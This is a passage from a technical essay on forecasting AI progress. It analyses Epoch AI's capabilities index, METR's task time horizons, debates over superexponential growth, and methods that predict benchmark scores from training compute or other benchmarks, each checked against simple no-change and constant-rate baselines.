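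The equation predicts that Z would score over 99% on the old benchmark, where it would be impossible to tell apart from any other strong model. The link between the benchmarks is fragile, though. If the new benchmark has 50 questions, X got one right. One more correct answer from X would make the new benchmark's slope 0.6 and its difficulty 5.3, which would raise Z's estimated capability from 5.1 to 7.0.

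Ho and colleagues had more data, with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They fitted all the scores at once, with a small penalty on extreme values. They used WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to fix the scale, and left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, which do little to link benchmarks together. Even so, only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score. The fit estimated 253 quantities, about one for every five scores.

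### The trend in capability

The equation doesn't include dates, so it doesn't force capability to rise steadily. Ho and colleagues still found that the record rose in a roughly straight line from 2023, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65). Three more years at this rate would bring the record to about 4.4 units by October 2028.

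The estimate depends little on which benchmarks are included. In 100 fits that each left out a random set of benchmarks, the median rate was 0.54, and 95% of the rates were between 0.43 and 0.64. The starting date matters more. Including the sparse results from before 2023 lowered the rate to 0.42 units a year (0.37 to 0.46) and the forecast for 2028 to about 3.8. The two intervals barely overlap, so neither fully describes the uncertainty.

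Ho and colleagues also ran a backtest, in which a straight line fitted to the records up to the start of September 2024 slightly underestimated progress over the following year. The version with older data had a larger error. They deliberately chose a hard date, just before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Every later record in their data came from a reasoning model. The backtest used only one starting date, but it covers the event in the series that would have been hardest to predict.

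### How soon an acceleration would show

A longer series might also give early warning if AI progress sped up. To check this, Ho and colleagues generated data with a known acceleration date. In a typical run, they simulated 600 models over ten years and tested each on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. Capability rose steadily until 2027 and then two, four or eight times as fast. They fitted two joined lines to the models that set new capability records, and counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set factor.

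With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months. Larger accelerations made little difference to detection time, but raising the noise from half to four times the usual level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The simulations included no acceleration smaller than a doubling, so they don't show how long a 30% speed-up, for example, would go unnoticed.

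The false alarms are a more serious problem. In simulated data with no acceleration, the method falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If progress really accelerated in 10 of every 100 periods and the method detected all 10, it would also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90, so fewer than one alarm in four would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag cases for further investigation.

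Three months of real data would also contain very few records. On Epoch AI's index, reasoning models set 13 records in the 21 months from September 2024, or about two every three months, so an analyst who declares an acceleration after three months is relying on perhaps two new data points.

When Ho and colleagues applied the method to real results, it put a break in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The new rate was 1.95 times the old one, just short of the factor of 2 they required.

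### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the same method for a regularly updated measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On 1 September 2026, two days before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8). GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 5 scored within a point of it, so the order of the top three was uncertain.

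The index provides an early check on the forecast for 2028. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 were 0.84 units apart on the original scale and are 20 points apart on the index, so the forecast's rate of 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. Adding eleven months at that rate to the record of October 2025 gives about 162, almost exactly the record of September 2026. The forecast has two years left to run, but unlike most fitted trends, it was made in advance.

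Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* examines whether the index has a trend break. It uses scores from December 2021 to December 2025, which contain 17 records. For each of 5,000 possible break dates, Epoch AI fitted two lines that met at that date. The best fit had a break at 8 April 2024, with the index rising 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after.

By AIC, the broken line had 13.5 times as much support as a single straight line. That figure omits the small-sample correction, which matters with only 17 points and reduces the ratio to about 4 to 1, or about 2 to 1 if the error variance counts as a parameter. Trying 5,000 possible break dates also gives the broken line more freedom than AIC's penalty for one extra parameter accounts for. This series alone is therefore modest evidence of a break.

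Epoch AI also refitted the lines to 2,000 random resamples of the 17 records. The broken line had the better AIC in 90% of them. The speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times (a 90% interval), and the date of the break ranged from March 2023 to August 2024. So progress probably sped up, but these data can't show whether the rate rose by a third or tripled, or whether the change came in 2023 or 2024.

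### Did reasoning models cause the break?

Progress could also speed up gradually, rather than shifting abruptly from one straight line to a steeper one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. Epoch AI backtested each curve repeatedly, adding one observation each time, and mainly compared the forecast errors over the following six months.

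Epoch AI compared ways of forecasting four series: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine learning problems. For the first three, the best forecasts came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

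The two-line model benefits from hindsight. The first test on the ECI used data up to June 2024, three months before the first reasoning models were released. A forecaster at that date could not have known that a second line would be needed, or what its slope would be.

The scores of models without reasoning also suggest that progress sped up earlier. In its September 2026 update, Epoch AI gives rates of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. But the highest score among the others barely rose between March 2023, when GPT-4 scored 126.2, and February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5. It then climbed 11 points in a year, to 137.6 by February 2025. The 6-point rate comes from a straight line that averages the flat year and the fast one. Reasoning models may have progressed faster still, but they can't explain why the other models sped up in the spring of 2024.

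WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not been training them for those conditions. The benchmark also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test for a break in the trend might have missed one. The other three series concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically, so developers can train models on many attempts. The speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

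### Measuring tasks in human time

METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and uses those times to measure difficulty instead of estimating it from the models' scores. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's paper on the method, puts the horizon of OpenAI's model o3 at about 110 minutes.

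To estimate a horizon, METR runs a model on the tasks and fits an S-curve to its successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The equation has the same form as Epoch AI's, with log h as the model's capability and log t as the task's difficulty. With β = 1 and a horizon of two hours, a model succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

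*Jacob Hilton's Shortform* offers a reason to expect this shape. Suppose that longer tasks have more steps, and that a model fails if the hardest step is beyond it. Suppose also that the difficulty of each step is a random draw, and that the model's ability is the largest of h such draws. For a task with t steps, there are h + t draws in total, and each is equally likely to be the largest. The model succeeds if the largest is one of its own, which has probability h/(h + t), the same as METR's curve with β = 1.

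Another explanation, from Toby Ord, is that a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work. The probability of success is then 0.5^(t/h), where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon, and it falls faster on long tasks than in Hilton's account. On a task four times as long as the horizon, it is 6%, compared with Hilton's 20%. Hilton thinks both explanations fit the data about equally well. They give the same 50% horizon, but would lead to considerably different forecasts of when models will become reliable on long tasks.

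### One year ahead, by three different windows

METR's paper reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the pace might have increased in 2024. The early evidence for a speed-up came from only six data points, according to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*. METR updated its tasks and estimates in January 2026, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives separate doubling times for three periods. The last column of the table extends each trend for one year from 320 minutes, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

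| Window | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Horizon after one more year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 92 hours |

The forecasts differ by a factor of nearly five, and all of them come from the same published series. A long window gives a steadier estimate but includes years when progress may have had other causes. A short window is more up to date but has very few points. The new estimates include only 11 record-setting models, and the trend since 2024 uses only some of those. (For the window since 2019, METR filled in the models from before 2023 with their old estimates.)

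The new tasks made the trend steeper, even though most individual estimates changed by less than the margin of error. METR's estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, near the start of the trend, and rose by 55% and 11% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, near the end. METR says that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two trends don't measure quite the same thing.

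METR could not re-estimate every model, so the new series has 14 models, down from 33 in the old one. This was partly because developers had withdrawn some models and partly because others would have needed a different harness. In March 2026, METR issued a correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of one doubling, and the horizon doubled seven or eight times between early 2024 and late 2025, so the correction affects the trend less than the choice of window does. Dror Poleg, who charts METR's results on his site, gives more recent estimates of the doubling time, about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, based on 26 models up to April 2026.

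### Running out of long tasks

The time horizon has no ceiling in principle, but METR can measure it only with the tasks it has. The January update raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, this lowered the upper end of the interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate, but the interval still ran from 170 to 729 minutes.

Models soon reached the limit of the improved task set. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least that level by the spring of 2026. When a model completes nearly all the longest tasks, we learn only that its horizon is longer than those tasks, so the series can saturate as a single benchmark does.

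METR also timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the time for the rest. If those estimates are too high, the horizons of the best models will be too high as well, and the trend will look steeper than it is. Timing people on such tasks means paying skilled programmers for days of work on each one, and some of the programmers will fail.

Epoch AI's scores can partly stand in for missing horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to about 60% of METR's models and checked it on the others:

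time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69·C − 4.58)

The formula relating capability to the horizon explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. This is less impressive than it sounds, because both measures rise over time and any two steadily rising series will be closely correlated. For October 2028, Ho and colleagues forecast a horizon of 17 weeks (95% interval 2.6 to 30). The formula gives the same horizon at a capability of 4.5 if a week has 168 hours, which is about 71 working weeks of 40 hours. The formula also magnifies small errors in capability, because an extra 0.1 units lengthens the horizon by 45%.

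### Exponential growth or something faster?

Under exponential growth, the horizon doubles at regular intervals. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, growth is "superexponential". Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The doubling times add up to 40 months, by which point the horizon would be infinite. With regular four-month doublings, it would be about 1,000 times its starting length after 40 months.

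The two curves differ enormously after 40 months but are hard to tell apart after 12, when the horizon would have grown 8-fold in the exponential case and about 10-fold in the other. That gap is much smaller than METR's margin of error for a single strong model. An analyst would need several more years of data, or much better measurements, to distinguish the curves by shape alone.

Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, thinks it is unreasonable to give more than about 5% weight to a superexponential fit to METR's measurements, leaving aside any extra boost from AI systems that speed up AI research. By contrast, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gave exponential and superexponential growth equal weight in its original forecast. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* explains that this forecast extended METR's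 trend to predict when AI would surpass the best human programmers.

In a reply under Hilton's post, the group mostly agreed with him that the data hardly distinguish between the two hypotheses. Its case for superexponential growth is mainly conceptual. The group argues that people seem to have general "meta-skills" that let them carry out projects of any length. For an AI system that acquired these skills, going from one-year to two-year projects might be much easier than going from one-hour to two-hour projects. Hilton doubts that such skills exist in the form the argument requires.

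A related argument is that an AI system better than people at everything should have an infinite time horizon, which regular doublings would never reach. But METR defines the horizon by how often a model succeeds, not by whether it succeeds more often than a person would. Even a superhuman system might fail half the time on some extremely long tasks, which would make its horizon finite. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* also objects that METR's tasks are very different from real jobs. An AI system that could do any real week-long job might well string many of them together into a year's work, but a measured horizon of one week would not show that a model could do any such job.

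Others think the faster growth has already started. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes progress in 50% horizons as superexponential. It argues that large, well-specified software tasks suit current models because the models can test their own work and keep trying, so an occasional mistake rarely ruins the result. If this explanation is right, horizons could grow very quickly on such tasks and much more slowly on work that needs good judgement and has no automatic check.

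Epoch AI's comparison of curves is also relevant to the dispute. Its two straight lines on a logarithmic scale represent exponential growth that switched to a faster rate when reasoning models arrived. A single smooth curve through the same data represents growth whose rate keeps rising. Both describe the past well, but the two lines imply a constant doubling time from now on, while the smooth curve implies that doubling times will keep getting shorter. Two straight lines did best in the tests, so the data slightly support Hilton's side.

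None of the eight curves levels off, so the comparison could not have found an S-shape. As with single benchmarks, a series that hasn't yet slowed gives almost no information about where it will level off. For now, the reasons to take an S-curve seriously come from arguments about the causes of growth rather than from the fit. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, for example, predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers gained a lot by rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and that this rapid increase can't continue once such training takes up a large share of their computing budget.

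Whether progress looks steady also depends on the choice of scale. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores just as well as the S-curve in their equation. Different equations stretch different parts of the capability scale, so a steady rise under one could bend upwards or downwards under another. The time a task takes a human is a more natural unit, but a forecaster still has to decide whether going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from one week to two.

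### What a single number leaves out

Giving each model a single capability score assumes that a model which is better at one thing is better at everything. Ho and colleagues found clear exceptions. Claude models did better than their scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether models can recognize places from images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Still, the equation explained 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. The capability score is therefore a reasonable guide to the general level of the best models, but a poor guide to how a particular model will do on an unusual test.

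The difficulty of a new benchmark is hard to estimate because hardly any model does well on it at first. When every score is near zero, a wide range of difficulties fits almost equally well, and Ho and colleagues think that their method tends to overestimate the difficulty. The invented model Z had this problem. The estimate improves as stronger models arrive, but this also changes the estimated capabilities of models already on the list.

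These changes have been small for the leading models. Between Epoch AI's December 2025 and September 2026 tables, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154.0 to 153.1 and GPT-5.2 rose from 152.0 to 153.3. A point is less than a month's progress at the recent rate. Weaker models moved more. Meta's Llama 3-70B, for example, rose by 3.4 points. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that smaller models have patchier coverage.

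However, even a one-point change can alter which models count as having set a record. GPT-5.2, which came out three weeks after Gemini 3 Pro, had not set a record by the December scores but had by the September scores. A forecaster who predicted in November that Gemini 3 Pro would still hold the record at the end of the year might have been right or wrong, depending on which scores were used to judge the forecast.

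Developers could also inflate the scores by training for well-known tests. Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities separately from benchmarks that the leading developers report and from benchmarks that they don't. The reported benchmarks gave scores 0.12 units higher, equal to about two and a half months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant (average p-value 0.22). This result makes a large distortion unlikely, but with only 19 benchmarks, the test can't rule out a modest one.

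The ECI and METR's series both show a speed-up in 2024, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be. They cover many of the same models, and both rely heavily on programming or mathematics. If developers began to concentrate on those skills in 2024, both series would speed up even if progress in other abilities did not.

### A baseline for the combined series

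These series are long enough for the simple rules that failed on single benchmarks. The September table contains 18 records, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and so 17 improvements. Averaging only earlier improvements gives a forecast for each one from the fourth onwards, or 14 forecasts in all. The no-change forecast misses the next record by 2.4 points on average. The mean of the last three improvements misses by 1.8, an exponential average with a = 0.5 by 1.7, and the mean of all past improvements by 1.4.

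Averages lagged badly on the video games because improvements kept shrinking. Improvements on the ECI vary a lot in size but don't steadily shrink, so the longest average does best there. Two jumps of more than 6 points, to o1-mini and then to o1 in late 2024, account for much of every rule's error.

Forecasts for a fixed date are a harder test because the no-change rule is then a credible baseline. The natural alternative is a constant-rate rule, which predicts that the record will rise over the next six months at the same pace as over the past year. The table applies both rules to the first day of each quarter and gives the errors in ECI points.

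| Forecast made | Record then | Record six months later | Error, no change | Error, same rate as past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 126.5 | 136.6 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| July 2024 | 130.0 | 142.7 | 12.7 | 10.8 |
| October 2024 | 136.6 | 144.6 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| January 2025 | 142.7 | 147.5 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| April 2025 | 144.6 | 150.0 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| July 2025 | 147.5 | 155.1 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| October 2025 | 150.0 | 158.6 | 8.6 | 1.9 |
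| January 2026 | 155.1 | 162.5 | 7.4 | 1.2 |

The constant-rate rule beats "no change" every time, with an average error of 4.4 points against 8.1. It fails just before the first reasoning models, as any such rule must. It then overshoots in the first three forecasts of 2025, because the year of data it extrapolates from still includes the jumps of late 2024. From July 2025 onwards, it misses by less than 2 points. A forecaster who claims to predict AI progress on this index should have to beat the constant-rate rule, since beating "no change" is easy on a series that keeps rising.

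The eight forecasts cover overlapping six-month periods, so they amount to about four independent tests. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves is the closest published equivalent. It tests a constant rate by fitting one straight line to all the past data, but it doesn't test a no-change forecast or a moving average. The line adapts slowly after a break in the trend because it gives old records as much weight as new ones.

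The same kind of test can be applied to METR's series on a logarithmic scale, where the constant-rate rule predicts that doublings will continue at their recent pace. The 11 record models in the January estimates would allow only a handful of forecasts, and the latest of these could not be checked because values above 16 hours are unreliable.

The quarterly test above also has a flaw that affects any backtest on the current tables. It uses scores as Epoch AI estimated them in September 2026, and a forecaster in July 2024 would have seen different ones. Economists face the same problem with revised growth figures and solve it by keeping a copy of every release. Anyone who saves each version of the ECI and of METR's estimates from now on will be able to run the test with the numbers forecasters had at the time.

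## Predicting scores from training compute and from other benchmarks

The constant-rate rule needs years of scores. Another approach is to look across many models from a short period for something that predicts their scores, such as the computing power used to train them or their results on other tests. If that predictor rises steadily, a forecaster can project it forward and convert the projected value into a score, even on a benchmark with little history.

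### From training compute to a score

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training text. Meta's Llama-2-7B has 7 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens, which gives about 8.4 × 10²² operations. The usual equation is

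log-odds of the score = a + b·log(compute)

David Owen applied this idea to BIG-Bench in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), he could predict the average score across many tasks but not the scores on individual tasks. An average is easier to predict because task-specific errors partly cancel out.

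Later work also found scores on single tasks hard to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published attempts to predict task scores from how well smaller models predict text. The results came close to the expected straight line in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

Compute is also hard to compare between generations of models. By the formula above, Llama-2-70B and the newer Llama-3-8B were trained with similar amounts of compute, 8.4 × 10²³ and 7.2 × 10²³ operations. In the data that Pimpale and colleagues collected, Llama-2-70B scored 24% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and Llama-3-8B scored 36%.

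### Results on other tests as the input

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto addressed this problem by replacing compute with measured capability. They collected standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families (sets of models of different sizes from one developer). They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that capture the most variation between models. The first component, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three captured about 97%.

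If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's values on these components, its predicted score on another test is

log-odds of the score = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

Within a family, the components rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, but each family has its own line. The equation can therefore combine families that differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability.

In the main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the equation to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B and predicted the scores of the 30 larger ones. They included four BIG-Bench tasks that earlier researchers had called "emergent" because models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly at a certain size. For two arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter because too many of the smaller models already had nearly perfect scores. The components predicted the larger models' scores much better than compute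 did. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, again with good results.

They have less evidence on agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. They held out the top 10% of models on two agent benchmarks, which meant GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one and only GPT-4 on the other. The predictions were accurate, which is encouraging, but with only two models this could easily be luck.

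The main test also splits models by capability rather than by date. It shows that the equation extends to more capable models, which is only part of what a forecast for a future date requires. The equation can predict a model's other scores only after someone has built the model and tested it on the standard benchmarks. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026), which applies the method to simulations of human behaviour, states the further assumption that the fitted relationship holds for models orders of magnitude beyond those observed.

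### Adding a date adds a second error

To forecast a score for a given date, an analyst first projects the input to that date and then converts it into a score. Suppose the model that holds the invented benchmark's record of 67% has a general capability rating of 1,300, and the highest rating rises by 100 points a year. The projected rating for next year is then 1,400. Suppose also that every 100 points adds 1 to the log-odds of the benchmark score. A score of 67% is 0.7 in log-odds, so next year's forecast is 1.7, or 85%.

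Suppose the projected rating has a standard error of 40 points, which is worth 0.4 in log-odds, and models with the same rating differ on the benchmark with a standard deviation of 0.3. If these errors are independent, their squares add:

√(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5

The 95% interval then runs from 67% to 94%. A forecaster who treated next year's rating as known would report 75% to 91%.

If the error in the rating comes mainly from a wrong growth rate, it doubles to 0.8 after two years, and the total rises to 0.85. The two errors may also be correlated, because a new training method could push ratings above their trend and raise scores on this benchmark by more than the ratings imply. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the one-year total would be 0.7 instead of 0.5.

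### Six methods and 38 models

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of making such forecasts. Each method used either training compute or release date to predict the score, either directly, through the first principal component, or through the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two models' answers.

They ran the backtest on 38 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which publishes results for open-weight models. They sorted the models by date into four groups and tested each method on the second, third and fourth groups, each time fitting it to all the earlier ones. Only frontier models counted, meaning those that no earlier model (or no model with less compute) had beaten. The table gives root-mean-square errors in percentage points.

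| Route to the score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Using the Arena rating as an intermediate step reduced the error of forecasts from dates but greatly increased the error of forecasts from compute.

Release date predicted scores well only because the test was limited to frontier models. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all models, the date alone gave an error of 14.6 points, compared with 6.8 for the principal component, 8.0 for the Arena rating and 10.2 for compute. Developers often release large and small models on the same day, so the date is a weak predictor of an arbitrary model's score.

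The study didn't score a no-change forecast or a moving average, but its appendix gives every model's date and scores, which is enough to test a forecast that the record at the end of each fitting period will stand. That forecast's error is 6 to 8 points if the errors for each benchmark and period are averaged, and 9 to 11 if the squared errors are pooled first. The spread within each range comes from how ties are treated and exactly how the groups are divided. The no-change forecast therefore did about as well as the best of the six methods.

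This is a poor result for the elaborate methods, because the test was limited to frontier models. That put the no-change forecast at a disadvantage by excluding every model that failed to reach the old record. The short test periods helped the no-change forecast, though, since some lasted only about two months. Most of the no-change forecast's error came from the spring of 2024, when the record rose from 60% to 81% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and from 7% to 38% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

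In mathematics, Qwen2-72B scored 38% in mid-2024, but its successor, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 1%, probably because the leaderboard failed to parse the newer model's answers correctly. An error like this can distort both the fitted curve and the test, especially with only 38 models.

### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on three agent benchmarks by predicting Arena rating from release date, and score from Arena rating. They used Arena ratings because these were available for nearly all leading models, while compute figures and full sets of benchmark scores were not.

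They made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, the effort developers put into getting the best performance out of a model. The low-elicitation forecasts for the first two benchmarks used 17 models in a simple harness with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The high-elicitation forecasts added the best results from public leaderboards.

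| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering, where 1 is the expert baseline) | 0.73 | not forecast |

The highest published score from January 2026 doesn't show whether the 54% forecast was right, because scores depend heavily on the harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in the simple harness and 62% in the best public one. A fair check would run the models of January 2026 in the same simple harness with the same limits.

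The 87% forecast is easier to compare with public results, but someone still has to choose which results count. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) records developers' own scores on SWE-bench Verified separately from independent ones. Limits on running time and text also matter, and developers often don't report them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists these limits for published results on SWE-bench Pro, a related test, but many of its entries are blank.

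The forecast also assumed a maximum score of 100%, which may be unattainable because some tests in SWE-bench Verified are faulty. The accuracy of the January 2026 forecasts is therefore still uncertain.

Pimpale and colleagues gave wide ranges for some dates. Their 95% interval for a high-elicitation score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified ran from October 2025 to September 2027. For matching the expert baseline on RE-Bench, it ran from August 2025 to May 2033. They calculated these intervals by repeatedly resampling the models, which measures how much the forecast depends on which models are in the sample but can't measure the effect of a new kind of model or a faulty test. They warned that progress could be faster than forecast because reasoning models had only just appeared.

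Checks of this sort are rare. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

### Compute after reasoning models

The usual compute estimate covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reasoning models also use a lot of compute in later training and while answering questions. Two models with the same initial training can therefore get very different scores.

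*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the link between compute and scores holds over time. Using thousands of open-weight models, the researchers drew an S-curve through the scores that 98% of models with a given amount of initial training compute should fall below. They fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it on models from the next, three times, on six benchmarks.

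Their baseline ignored compute and carried forward one score per benchmark, set so that 98% of the earlier models fell below it. This is the closest to a no-change forecast in the main comparisons of these studies, none of which includes a moving average. The share of later models below the baseline differed from the intended 98% by 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. The S-curve's error was 21% lower than the baseline's on a measure that also depends on how far each score lies from the line. A step function with one level for each range of compute did almost as well as the S-curve on this measure.

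Compute evidently helps, but these errors don't show how closely the curve would predict the next record. A curve can have the right share of models below it and still be far below the best one. Zhang and colleagues also tested the curve only within the range of compute used to fit it, while forecasts of frontier models usually have to go beyond it.

The curve stayed fairly stable on four of the six benchmarks but kept rising on hard mathematics. In a separate fit, Zhang and colleagues estimated the score that the best models with 13 billion parameters could reach. Between the earliest and latest dates in their data, this score rose from 3% to 94% on mathematics and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Developers may have trained the later models on more text, so model size is an imperfect measure of compute. But a curve fitted to the early models would still have been useless for predicting the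 later mathematics scores.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replaced the fixed curve with a neural network trained on the training histories of many open models. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. Logistic curves are a standard method, but they may be easier to beat than a forecast that repeats the last observed score, which the forecasters in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* struggled to improve on.

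Public estimates of training compute are often unavailable for the most advanced models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined 62 selected models and found no public estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed model from 2026. Only seven of the 62 had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. The sample includes many of the models that forecasters care about most, though it doesn't cover every model. Costa points out that the missing values shouldn't be treated as random, because disclosure depends on the developer and has changed over time.

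### Filling in the scores of a new model

Forecasters can predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others without knowing its training compute. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covered 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They described each model with two numbers plus an overall level, and used the known scores to estimate the rest. When they hid some of the known scores at random, the median error in predicting them was 4.6 points.

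They also ran a test closer to forecasting. For each of 27 models, they fitted the method only to scores from models released earlier, then used a few of the new model's scores to predict the rest.

| Scores revealed for the new model | Median error in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 2.6 |

The last figures make the predictions look more accurate than they were, because the revealed scores counted as predictions with zero error. If a model has 21 known scores and ten are revealed, ten of the 21 errors are zero, and the median error is the smallest of the other eleven. The figure for one revealed score better reflects how hard it is to predict a new model's scores.

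Zeng and Papailiopoulos also had GPT-5.5 predict hidden scores from the results of similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points with the names of the models and benchmarks and 4.7 without them. The names may have let it draw on useful knowledge about a model, but it may also have recalled the published score. A backtest with real names can therefore make a language model look better at forecasting than it is.

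Even when scores on two tests are closely linked, the relationship depends on the scale used to measure progress. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU-Pro with their scores on the older MMLU. A gain on MMLU went with a gain on MMLU-Pro that was about 0.98 times as large in log-odds, but 1.31 times as large in percentage points. With only six models, the comparison could reliably detect a departure from a factor of 1 only if it was about 25% or larger. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure would take about 23 models.

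### Many models from few periods

A table of 38 models looks like much more evidence than a list of five records, but models from the same period have errors in common. Suppose each period shifts every score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds, and individual models vary by another 0.3. The average of 38 models from one period then has a standard error of

√(0.3² + 0.3²/38) = 0.30

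Nearly all of this comes from the shared shift. Sixteen models spread evenly over four periods would give a standard error of √(0.3²/4 + 0.3²/16) = 0.17, even though that is fewer than half as many models.

The backtest by Pimpale and colleagues used 38 models released between March 2023 and September 2024, none of which was a reasoning model. These data could show how scores on different tests were related during those eighteen months, but not how often such relationships stop holding. The test by Zhang and colleagues used far more models, but its three test periods together covered only nine months.

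## How well people have forecast benchmark scores

People forecasting a benchmark score can use information that formulas leave out, such as a rumour about an unreleased model or a paper on a new training method. Since 2021, several organisers have collected such forecasts and compared them with the results. They seldom also compared them with a mechanical rule, but where they published a starting score, the error of a no-change forecast is the difference between that score and the result.

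### MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

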